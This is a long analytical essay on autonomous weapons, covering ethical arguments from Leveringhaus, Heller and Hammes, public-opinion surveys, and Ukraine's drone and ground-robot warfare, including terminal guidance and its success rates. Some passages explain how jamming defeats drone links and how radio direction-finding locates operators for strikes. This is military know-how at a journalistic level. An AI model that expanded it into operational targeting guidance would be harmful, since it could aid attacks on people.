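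Leveringhaus does not think his argument justifies an absolute prohibition on autonomous weapons. Enemy soldiers have no right to mercy, so a large enough reduction in casualties could outweigh the loss of human agency. He places the burden of proof on those who want autonomous weapons. They cannot meet it by appealing to the safety of an operator on another continent, because autonomy adds almost nothing to that safety. They have a better case when the crew is near the front, but only if safer ways of controlling the drone would not work.

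In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller lists precision, speed and force protection as the main military advantages of autonomous weapons, and argues that critics compare them with an idealised human soldier. Real soldiers misperceive things, get tired and act out of fear or anger. They can spare someone they could lawfully kill, but they can also murder a prisoner. Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon applies rules people gave it and decides nothing itself, so the people who chose which kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill.

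Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that programming a weapon whose exact actions nobody can predict is different from deciding to kill in the moment. Leveringhaus agrees with Heller that the programmer makes the general decision. His objection still stands because it concerns whether anyone can change that decision when a particular person comes into view. Heller's best reply is that this last-minute freedom does more harm than good. That is a factual question, and the answer is probably different for a frightened infantryman than for a drone operator who is in no danger. If fear is a major cause of wrongful killing, remote control already removes much of that fear.

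Riesen argues that a machine can hold its fire and take risks that would be unreasonable for a soldier, because the army loses only hardware if the machine waits too long. But he also concedes that this is equally true of a remotely piloted drone.

The military case for autonomy is mainly about fighting a large war. Hammes (2023), a retired US Marine colonel, writes in *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that both sides in Ukraine were using hundreds of drones at a time and jamming each other's links. Autonomous drones would not need a radio link or satellite navigation, and an army could fly far more of them at once. Hammes thinks it would be unethical to send citizens to war without the weapons they need to win. He adds that a person still programs and launches each weapon and that commanders remain responsible for its use.

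This argument is about protecting a whole army by making it more effective, so it applies even where drone crews gain no extra protection. Hammes himself says that the United States was right to refuse autonomous weapons for its long hunts for individual suspects, because analysts, lawyers and senior officers had time to consider each strike. He and Human Rights Watch agree about that kind of mission.

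Human Rights Watch doubts that armies could keep autonomous weapons to the situations that justify them, and cites cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Supporters said armies could fire them at military targets in empty desert, but armies used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Hammes is just as sceptical that a ban would work, since past attempts to restrict useful weapons, from the medieval church's ban on crossbows to the naval treaties after the First World War, only briefly slowed their spread.

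Claims about precision and speed also depend on the weapon. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, suggests that machines might shoot more accurately than tired or angry soldiers, but could fail in situations their programmers did not foresee. He sees little ethical difference between existing guided missiles and an autonomous munition that someone fires at a known kind of target. He worries more about an aircraft that patrols by itself in search of insurgents, because it has to do much more of the work of telling fighters from civilians. Speed matters most against incoming missiles, which may arrive faster than a person can respond, and much less against a house that a drone has been watching all day.

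### Whether safer weapons make war easier to start

Governments may be slower to start a war if they expect to lose soldiers. Human Rights Watch (2012) accepted that replacing troops with machines could save military lives, but warned that it could also make going to war easier and shift the burden of conflict onto civilians. That would also weaken the case for these weapons under Strawser's principle, which applies only if the safer weapon does not make the world worse.

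Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make it easier to go to war. He thinks critics understate it, because weapons that killed fewer civilians would remove another reason for restraint. But he notes that most weapons of the past century have also made war easier for their users, so the objection applies to modern warfare in general. Jenkins adds that easier intervention is sometimes good, and mentions the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when a government might have used force to save lives. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can show how a weapon affects the number of wars, since we cannot observe the same history without it.

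The use of drones shows how the effect might work on a smaller scale. Hurst (2016), in *Intervention and the Looming Choices of Autonomous Warfighting*, cites a US government release that counted 473 counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities between January 2009 and December 2015 and recorded no deaths of American pilots. Without drones, the government might have sent crewed aircraft or special forces, so the count does not prove that drones caused the strikes. But it would be surprising if the lack of risk had made no difference.

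If fear of losing soldiers is the main restraint on a government, autonomous weapons weaken that restraint more than remotely piloted ones do only where remote control still leaves soldiers at risk. Replacing a drone crew in Nevada with software would hardly change the political risk of a strike, because voters already expect no American deaths. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a survey experiment by the Center for a New American Security, tested whether people would more readily send a drone into danger, or shoot one down, than an aircraft with people aboard. It compared drones with crewed aircraft, so it cannot show whether autonomy has a further effect.

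Autonomy could still make force easier to use in other ways. Hurst, a US Army reserve officer, describes smart mines that could lie around an enemy's harbours for months and attack certain types of ship, and sensors and guns that would let fewer people defend a foreign base. Unlike remote pilots in Nevada, these systems would reduce the number of soldiers an intervention needs near the fighting. Leveringhaus points to secrecy, since an aircraft that does not have to communicate with a pilot could enter a country unnoticed, destroy a building and leave, and a government might find such an attack easier to deny. Autonomy could also let a government carry out many more attacks with the same number of staff.

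Hurst expects the temptation to depend on the opponent. The United States has attacked weak countries without their permission but has avoided direct strikes on Russia or China, which could hit back, and he thinks autonomous weapons would follow the same pattern. E-International Relations notes that most of the countries that favour a ban on autonomous weapons are developing countries, and that richer countries have intervened in some of them. Neither source offers direct evidence that autonomy leads to more wars. Their examples suggest that the greater danger is more small or secret attacks by strong countries on weaker ones.

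### What survey experiments have found

In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 68% of those with an opinion opposed the move toward fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Active-duty troops were among the strongest opponents, at 73%. Veterans and military families were also more opposed than the general public. Many of the people these weapons are supposed to protect therefore did not want them, although the survey predates the drone war in Ukraine. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, also cited by Human Rights Watch, 56% opposed developing and using the weapons. The most common reason was that humans should always make decisions about life and death.

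Good Authority reports that Americans who favoured autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect "our troops" or national security, and that few mentioned foreign civilians.

These surveys covered autonomous weapons in general. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two experiments that tested whether American respondents' opposition changed with the circumstances. Some were asked to assume that the weapons would protect US troops from attack more effectively than the alternatives. Respondents were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American forces, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so.

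Carpenter criticised this approach in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She objected to using such results in a legal debate, because campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate the "dictates of public conscience", a standard in the laws of war. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), crediting her with showing how widespread opposition was. His experiments nonetheless show that many people would make exceptions.

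Those exceptions depend on the assumption that an autonomous weapon protects troops better than any alternative, which may be false. Respondents asked to suppose this are in effect considering an operator near the front who can leave after launch. The assumption would be wrong for an operator in Nevada, who is already far from the fighting. A fairer test of Strawser's principle would ask people whether they still wanted the autonomous weapon if a remotely piloted drone kept the same soldiers just as safe.

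A newer experiment compares autonomous weapons with human-operated ones more directly, but on accidents rather than troop protection. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three concerns in a large sample of Americans: that autonomous weapons might cause accidents, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed the weapons were more or less prone to error than human-operated ones. They found limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition. An autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than a remotely piloted drone would therefore probably win more public support, even if it didn't make its operators any safer.

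## Drone pilots and armed ground robots at the Ukrainian front

Unlike Reaper pilots, who go home at the end of a shift, Ukrainian FPV pilots mostly work in shelters that Russian weapons can reach, and Russia has a special organisation that hunts them. Remote control still makes them safer than the infantry by keeping them out of the trenches.

### An FPV team and its position

The smallest drone crews have two people. In one crew described by the Ukrainian news site hromadske, the pilot handles the controller and the drone, while an engineer arms the explosive, carries the drone outside and checks the generator. That crew drops bombs from small quadcopters, but FPV crews divide the work similarly. In The Times' *Inside Ukraine's deadly drone war*, a co-pilot urges the pilot on as their drone dives at a Russian soldier. Larger teams add people who follow the local fighting, take requests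 from other units and direct the pilot to the target.

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio signal, which weakens with distance and may not get past a hill or a row of trees. The crew therefore has to put its antenna somewhere high and exposed, such as on a mast, and runs a cable from there to the shelter so that they can stay underground.

Someone also has to keep bringing the crew drones, batteries, fuel and food. A battalion commander with the call sign "Saint" told UNITED24 Media's *Drones Make War Deadlier* that his brigade used about 1,000 drones a month to support roughly 30 soldiers. Saint said Russian attack drones widened the danger zone behind Ukrainian lines from 5 to 30 kilometres in 2025. He first noticed the change when three or four drones began patrolling a quiet road 15 kilometres from the front. Two weeks later the Russians destroyed his unit's van at another position, though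 nobody was hurt. Many units now lose up to two vehicles a month.

The military analyst Mick Ryan told ABC 17 News that driving is difficult or impossible within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. Drone crews that cannot drive also have to walk, carrying their equipment.

### Rubicon's campaign against pilots

Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies in August 2024. It buys and tests drones, trains operators and sends its own crews to the front. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) estimates that Rubicon grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026, which lowered the quality of its recruits and strained its supply system.

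RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* reports that some of the unit's crews specialise in hunting surveillance drones and others in hunting heavy bombers, and that Rubicon also locates Ukrainian drones and their operators from their radio signals. A suitable receiver can find the direction of a transmitter, and the lines from two receivers in different places cross at the antenna. A surveillance drone can then watch the area for a parked vehicle or an engineer stepping outside. The Financial Times reported that Rubicon could detect operators up to 10 kilometres from the front, according to prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*.

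The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports that Rubicon also attacks the crews' supply routes, antennas and Starlink terminals, which many Ukrainian units use for satellite internet. A crew that loses its connection may survive but have to stop flying or send someone outside to replace the equipment.

Rubicon published video of 31 strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. The Kyiv Independent could not verify them all, and a unit chooses which strikes to publish. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks strikes, found that by September 2025 more than 25% of Rubicon's strikes had hit drones and another 15% had hit radar, communications and jamming equipment. These figures show what Rubicon was trying to destroy, but not how many pilots it killed.

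Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told RFE/RL that one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators at one location in a single week. Such losses would put the drone unit out of action, but that week was exceptionally bad. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2025) claimed in March that very few operators had died in the whole war because they worked from safe shelters. Rubicon had begun its systematic attacks on pilots only a month earlier, so both accounts may be roughly right for the periods they cover. Neither gives a casualty rate for the whole front.

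### Ukrainian strikes on Russian control posts

Ukraine hunts Russian pilots too. "They are hunting us; we are hunting them," a Ukrainian drone soldier said in RFE/RL's *Drone Attacks Even The Odds For Ukrainian Frontline Units*. In autumn 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps made Russia's Rubicon unit a priority during an operation called Vivaldi. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said that his troops used drones without limit on every Rubicon position they found and that the unit's morale fell sharply (Zoria 2026, *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*). Yehor Lohinov of RFE/RL's Ukrainian service reported that Biletskyi also said Rubicon's operators had left their positions because of losses. Biletskyi had an obvious interest in describing his operation as a success.

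In November Ukraine said it had hit four Russian drone control posts in one day, including one of Rubicon's. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*, places the other three near Oleshky and Bilytske and in Russia's Bryansk region, and reports that Ukraine was still assessing Russian losses. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Ukraine Hits the COMMAND Network Behind Russia's Drone Attacks*, describe what may be the same attack on Rubicon, in which Ukrainian forces struck its base and ground control station in occupied Berdiansk, 106 kilometres behind the front, more than ten times. Ukrainian officials reported deaths or injuries among instructors, but nobody has confirmed how many.

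Berdiansk is far beyond the range of ordinary FPV drones, so a control station there is protected from the cheapest and most numerous weapons, but not from longer-range ones. A large, permanent base is also a more worthwhile target for an expensive weapon than a two-person crew is. Sokolov (2026) similarly argues, in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, that Rubicon's centralised structure leaves the whole organisation vulnerable to precision strikes.

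### Which losses autonomy could prevent

None of the reported figures separates pilots killed at the controls from crew members killed on the road or while launching a drone. This matters because making the drone autonomous after launch would remove different dangers than moving the pilot to the rear.

| Stage | Main danger | If the drone needs no pilot after launch | If the pilot works far to the rear |
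|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling to and from the position | Attack drones over roads and paths | No safer | Pilot safer, engineer still exposed |
| Fetching drones, fuel and food | Attack drones over roads and paths | No safer, unless a smaller crew needs fewer trips | Fewer people to supply at the front |
| Arming and launching | Surveillance drones see the engineer; the explosive may go off | No safer | Pilot safer, engineer still exposed |
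| Flying the drone | The enemy traces the antenna and attacks the shelter | Safer if the crew leaves or stops transmitting | Pilot safer; engineer can stay away from the antenna |

Rubicon's radio tracking mainly threatens crews during the flight, so a drone that flew without a link to its pilot could prevent some of the losses Lee described. Saint's examples are mostly vehicles hit while supplying or moving a unit, and autonomy after launch would not protect their drivers. If the pilot moved to the rear, one member of a two-person crew would avoid all four dangers, and a person would still make the firing decision.

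### How jamming breaks a data link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands or the drone's video, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The pilot cannot steer a drone that has stopped receiving commands, but if only the video is lost, the pilot can still steer without seeing where the drone is going. Saint described a Russian system that Ukrainians call "Shtora", or curtain, which detects the frequency a drone uses for video and broadcasts noise on it, so that the pilot's screen suddenly goes blank.

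Commands are easiest to jam near the target. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot's antenna and 100 metres from a jammer of the same power, the jammer is 100 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes improve the pilot's chances, while hills and buildings can make them worse. To block the video, the enemy has to jam the pilot's antenna instead of the drone, and it helps to know where that antenna is.

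No jammer covers every frequency well, and both armies keep switching to new frequencies. Saint's unit recovered Russian drones whose custom-made video transmitters used uncommon frequencies. Kulish (2026) reports in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* that a Ukrainian air defence officer near Kharkiv said in December 2026 that his side still could not reliably jam Rubicon's newest frequencies. The radio link is therefore unreliable but still usable.

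### Ways to keep a person in control

Terminal guidance is one answer to jamming, but several others leave the pilot in control until impact.

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable as light, so radio jamming cannot interrupt them. The cable also gives off no radio signal for the enemy to trace, though the crew's other radios and Starlink terminal still might. Rubicon used these drones to cut Ukraine's main supply route into the Russian region of Kursk, and on December 1, 2026 a fibre-optic drone appeared over the centre of Kharkiv. Forces News' *Drone kills* shows a drone with what the Ukrainian group Ptashka claimed was a 50-kilometre spool. The spool's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and the cable can snag or break. Used cable left on the ground can also entangle ground robots.

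A relay receives the signal and sends it on. A relay on a high building or another drone can get the signal past a hill and let the pilot work much further away. But the enemy can jam or destroy each relay, and someone has to install or launch it.

A pilot can work from almost anywhere with a satellite connection. A technician in a Ukrainian robot unit told Washington Monthly (2026) that a person could operate one of its Starlink-controlled ground robots from New York. Satellite internet adds some delay and may drop out, which is less of a problem for a robot moving at walking pace than for an FPV drone diving at a moving vehicle.

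| Method | Range | Extra cost | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Limited by terrain, distance and jamming | Little | Whole crew, plus an antenna the enemy can trace |
| Fibre-optic cable | Length of the cable, possibly up to 50 km | A spool for each drone, and a smaller explosive | Whole crew, though the drone's link gives off no radio signal |
| Radio relay | Much longer, depending on the number and position of relays | Relay equipment and people to maintain it | Launch crew and whoever places the relays |
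| Satellite | Anywhere with a connection | A terminal on each machine, often lost with it | Launch crew |

Cable is probably the best of these for a fast drone under heavy jamming, because the pilot keeps a clear picture to the end of the flight. A satellite link protects the pilot better. Both still need a forward crew, because the drone must launch within range of its target.

### Assaults by ground robots

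Armed ground robots can take over some of the most dangerous infantry work. Some carry machine guns or grenade launchers on a wheeled or tracked chassis, while others carry explosives and blow up at the target. Ground robots can carry much heavier explosives than small aerial drones, but they are slower and easier to see.

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke, in the Kharkiv region, without sending infantry in the first wave. Boyer (2025) reports in the US Army analysis *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* that the brigade used more than 50 air and ground machines. Some of the aerial drones watched the area, laid mines and relayed communications. The ground robots reportedly included machine-gun vehicles and small carriers loaded with anti-tank mines. The brigade had begun planning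 in July, and its operators rehearsed extensively.

After the Russians left their positions, Ukrainian soldiers went in to secure them. Mud stopped two machines, but according to Boyer the brigade lost none to Russian fire. 404 Media quotes a Wall Street Journal account, based on footage of the fighting, of a Russian drone that nearly destroyed a ground robot. The robot fired back at the Russian line with its machine gun. Some of the Ukrainian drones used software to help them reach their targets, so not every machine was under manual control throughout.

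In summer 2025 the Third Assault Brigade attacked a trench in the same region. It had already lost soldiers trying to storm it. Deccan Herald reports that an aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way for several robots, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. One robot drove in and blew itself up while the others waited. The Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and two of them walked out.

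In a July 2025 post quoted by Defense One (2026), the brigade said it had done this without infantry or losses. Washington Monthly reports that there was "almost no infantry support" and that a Ukrainian soldier approached once the prisoners were lying on the ground. Infantry did not have to storm the trench, but at least one soldier seems to have been nearby.

In late February 2026, Khartiia attacked a school in Kupiansk with ground robots whose operators sat in a city far from the front. Relays carried the video and commands. Russian soldiers were using the school to store ammunition and launch drones, and had hung nets over its windows to keep FPV drones out. The robots set off at night in a snowstorm. One fired rockets to drive the soldiers away from the windows. Two others then exploded in or near the building, one carrying more than 225 kilograms of explosives. The company commander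 said the building collapsed on at least nine Russians, and that an aerial drone killed a tenth who had crawled out. People still had to load the explosives and start the robots close enough for them to drive to the school.

On June 25, 2026, the 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade used drone boats to land armed robots on the Russian-occupied Kinburn Spit in southern Ukraine, where one robot fired on a Russian installation. Trench Art's *Ukraine Just Organized The First All-Robot D-Day* (2026) judged that the landing was probably more of an experiment than a serious military operation, and that the terrain favoured the robots. Still, the brigade tested a landing without putting soldiers on the beach.

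Robots also took part in Operation Vivaldi. *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots* (Zoria, 2026) quotes an officer who stressed that reconnaissance units had located Russian command posts and communications, which the corps hit to cause panic. The robots' success therefore cannot be assessed separately from the intelligence and other weapons that supported them.

A larger robot attack failed in November 2026, when Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines near Lyman with no infantry. The robots included vehicles with automatic grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reports that people controlled the robots remotely and that no Ukrainians died in the assault. Russian drones defeated the attack,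 as Axe (2026) explains in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

That is convincing about the losses of life and equipment. If these robots cost $10,000 to $30,000 each, a common range for Ukrainian ground robots, losing all 28 would have cost less than $1 million. But the attack did not dislodge the Russians. If the Ukrainians needed that position urgently, they might still have had to send infantry.

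### Forty-five days in place of infantry

In the best-known defensive example, the Third Assault Brigade used a single robot in place of infantry for 45 days in 2025. The brigade's ground-robot unit, NC-13, used a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* describes the Droid as a reconnaissance and combat robot with a remotely controlled turret.

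Aerial drones watched for Russian soldiers. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired the ground robot's gun, a spokesperson for the Third Army Corps said in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The spokesperson said that the operator was about 10 kilometres away and that no Ukrainians died.

The mission in which NC-13's armed robot "held a position for 45 days" was less continuous than that phrase suggests. The unit's commander told Business Insider (*A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*) that the robot went to several positions as local commanders requested it. Every two days it drove back to a crew sheltering about four kilometres from the line, who checked the gun, loaded ammunition and recharged the battery. This took four hours at first and two after the unit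 bought extra batteries. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that the robot replaced an infantry team at a contested crossroads by day and withdrew to cover each evening. Other weapons must have covered the crossroads while it was away, or the Russians did not exploit the gap.

The sources also disagree on the date of the mission. Washington Technology places it in the summer, and Washington Monthly at the end of the year. The later date is more likely, because Business Insider reports that NC-13 became a separate company only in September. Most of what we know comes from the unit itself, which raises money from the public for its robots.

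Even with these qualifications, the robot reduced soldiers' exposure to attack. Infantry in a forward position are exposed day and night and may have to walk for hours to get there. The robot's crew worked four kilometres back, where Russian drones could still reach them but Russian infantry probably could not.

### Mission counts and failures

Ukrainian ground robots carried out about 2,900 missions in November 2025 and more than 9,000 in March 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August. The November and March figures probably include missions of every kind, although Deccan Herald describes them as armed missions. In an April speech, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy counted only 22,000 ground-robot missions of all kinds in the previous three months. The defence ministry has counted more than 203,000 missions in 2026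 and describes them as "logistics and evacuation", according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

According to Third Army Corps figures reproduced in JL (2026), *Ukraine's 3rd Corps Ran 18,000 Ground Robot Missions, Inc 600 Wounded Evacs*, the corps ran more than 18,000 missions in its first year, moved 4,500 tons of cargo and evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers. Each evacuation by robot spared a rescue team a dangerous trip, though some rescuers would have survived it. These figures are more useful than Zelenskyy's statement that the 22,000 missions meant "lives were saved more than 22,000 times", which assumes that a soldier would have died on every trip.

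Ground robots often fail to reach their targets. A writer for Washington Monthly watched NC-13 send three explosive robots toward a Russian bunker about 50 kilometres from the control room. A commander, three operators and a navigator guided them for five hours. A few kilometres from the target, one Russian drone hit two of the robots, and the explosion destroyed the third. The crew then went home to sleep. NC-13 reports that 75% of the vehicles it sends into the zone complete their missions, but nobody outside the unit appears to have checked this figure.

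Most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald. If they capture a trench, soldiers have to follow to hold it, or at least to change the batteries. Ammunition also runs short. Third Army Corps officials warn that an experienced aerial drone pilot cannot simply take over a ground robot, because crossing terrain is much harder.

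Russia's ground robots face the same dangers. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026 and that the losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022, possibly because the larger figure includes robots that Ukraine damaged but did not destroy. If the claim about supply runs is right, robots protect soldiers only as long as an army can replace lost robots fast enough.

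According to the Lowy Institute, Biletskyi has predicted that robots could reduce the infantry needed at the front by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and by up to 80% later. Some soldiers would move into supply, repair and control teams, and those who stayed at the front might have to cover more ground, so a lower requirement would not prove that robots had saved the same share of soldiers.

### What people saw, and who fired

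NC-13's deputy commander told Washington Monthly that "only a man can pull the trigger." Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst quoted by Washington Technology, attributes this caution to the children and elderly people who still live in the areas where armed ground robots fight. Kirichenko (2025) interviewed two Ukrainian drone pilots who held similar views. One of them accepted the use of software to help with targeting, but only after a person has identified the threat.

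The summer 2025 surrender shows how human control can stop an attack on soldiers who are giving themselves up. The operators had robots ready to destroy the trench when a cardboard sign appeared above it. They held back, let the soldiers come out and watched them on camera. An autonomous weapon would have needed to recognise the sign, or some other signal of surrender, and stop. The operators could also wait because a trick would have put only a robot at risk.

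Operators do not always use that freedom to show mercy, and some find ways to make killing easier to bear. In *'Never look at the face'* (Terajima, 2026), Dmytro Havinskyi, who flew bomb-dropping drones until 2023, said he avoided looking at Russian soldiers' faces before he killed them. Another former pilot said the screen protected him from the smells and screams he had known at the front.

In these cases, remote control protected infantry while people still decided when to fire. Letting software make that decision would not have freed the two machines stuck in the mud near Hlyboke or charged the Droid's battery. Near Lyman, the robots needed better protection from aerial drones. Software that fired at incoming drones might have helped, and it would not have needed to choose which Russian soldiers to kill.

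Better automatic driving would probably help more. NC-13 used three operators and a navigator for five hours to move three robots. If the robots could follow a route and avoid obstacles themselves, they could keep moving through a short loss of signal, and one person could supervise several and take control when they reached the enemy. The Droid's maker says it can already plot its own course, but how well it does this in combat is unclear.

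The case for letting a robot fire by itself is strongest for a gun guarding a position under jamming. If the link fails as Russian soldiers approach, a remotely controlled gun cannot fire. A cable or a second link might keep it working, and aerial drones or artillery could cover the gap. If all of these failed, autonomous fire might save the position and the soldiers behind it. But the gun might also shoot at civilians, at men trying to surrender or at Ukrainians coming to change its battery.

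In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, set a goal of taking a Russian position within 12 months using robots and drones that work together under shared algorithms, with no infantry in the assault (YAC News, *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots*, 2026). Khartiia's robots had already driven Russians from their positions without infantry in the first wave, so the shared algorithms would be a larger change than the absence of infantry. The algorithms could coordinate the machines' movements and still leave every decision to fire to a person.

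## Drones that finish an attack after a person picks the target

Many Ukrainian FPV drones now have terminal guidance, which Ukrainians often call "last-mile" targeting. A person still selects each target, and software completes the attack even if the radio link fails.

### How an attack works

Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes an attack with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission so that Russian soldiers cannot use the guidance if they capture the drone. The pilot then flies the drone towards the target manually, watching live video and a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the signal fades, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. The drone may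 then fly clear of the jamming, allowing the pilot to regain control.

Once the pilot has seen and confirmed a target, the guidance takes over. With a module from The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target, such as a moving truck. One algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline.

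Simple systems follow a patch of contrast in the picture. More advanced ones can classify objects, which helps them stay locked on when something partly hides the target (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, *Mapping the MilTech War*, 2026). In both cases the pilot, not the system, has judged that the shape is a truck and that it is Russian.

Guidance works well against the small jammers that protect a single vehicle or position, which reach only about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from 500 metres no longer needs its pilot by the time it enters the jammed area. Guidance also helps where there is no jamming. A drone can lose its signal when it dives behind a hill. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS, and a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 metres in two seconds.

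Terminal guidance shortens the part of the flight that depends on the link, but the link still has to work until the pilot has marked the target. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, says in 24 Kanal's *The Last 500 Metres of the War* (2026) that the whole concept is in danger if the pilot cannot get a clear enough picture to lock on. The more heavily the enemy jams the area around a target, the better the link the pilot needs to see it.

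### The last chance to stop

According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 to 36 seconds. The link to the drone determines what the pilot can do in that time.

| | Link still works after lock-on | Link fails after lock-on |
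|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Yes, and the picture improves as the drone gets closer | No, the pilot's last look was before the link failed |
| Correct the aim | Slightly, with the control stick | No |
| Abort the attack | Yes, if there is time and the system lets the pilot take over | No |

If the link fails immediately after lock-on, the pilot will have judged the target without seeing it any closer. A pilot who marks a vehicle from 1,000 metres may see that it is a van, but not who is inside. A pilot who flies the drone by hand sees the target in more detail as the drone approaches, and can still turn away at the end.

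Without terminal guidance, an FPV drone that loses its link usually crashes. With guidance, some of those drones hit their targets instead, including a few whose pilots would have called off the attack after a closer look. The risk of a mistaken strike is probably small when the target is a tank in a field between the armies. It is greater when the target is a van on a road far behind the front, where civilians also drive.

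### Where the success rates come from

Bondar reports that guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews, not from a count of launches and hits. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with them, but some of those companies sell the technology.

The study describes the change as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its figures imply a larger one. Going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold increase, and even the smallest increase between the two ranges, from 20% to 70%, is 3.5-fold.

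The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. For a pilot who already hits 40% of the time, a 75% success rate is less than twice as good. Guidance probably helps beginners most. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

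A strike counted as a "success" may not destroy the target. Ukrainian operators expect a guided drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the tank's weakest point. The study also does not make clear whether the 70–80% success rate covers every launch or only the drones that got close enough to lock on. If 60 of 100 launched drones get that close and 80% of those hit, only 48 of the 100 launches produce a hit.

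The Fourth Law, whose module costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS, makes a more modest claim. In September 2025 its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the module had made strikes two to four times as effective, according to Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media. Starting from 15%, that would mean a success rate of 30–60%. Bondar interviewed Azhnyuk, among others, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

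In early trials of the module, all of the first ten launches hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. That result almost rules out a true success rate of 15%, but a drone with a 75% success rate would hit every target in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. Ten launches are therefore too few to show whether the drone is better than that.

The best evidence from 2026 is a test of seven companies' drones, which Ukraine's defence ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven passed.

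A drone that hits 75% of the time has an 84% chance of passing such a test, so Bondar's figures imply about six passes out of seven. But the test was too short to confirm those figures. If all seven drones had a true success rate of 60%, at least six would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. The ministry's account also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or bad weather, which crews at the front have to deal with.

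### How many drones it takes to hit a target

If each drone has a probability *p* of hitting, and the crew has *n* drones, the chance of at least one hit is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

At a 15% success rate, 15 drones have about a 91% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.85¹⁵), and 14 drones have just under a 90% chance. At a 75% success rate, two drones are enough to exceed 90%, because both miss only about 6% of the time.

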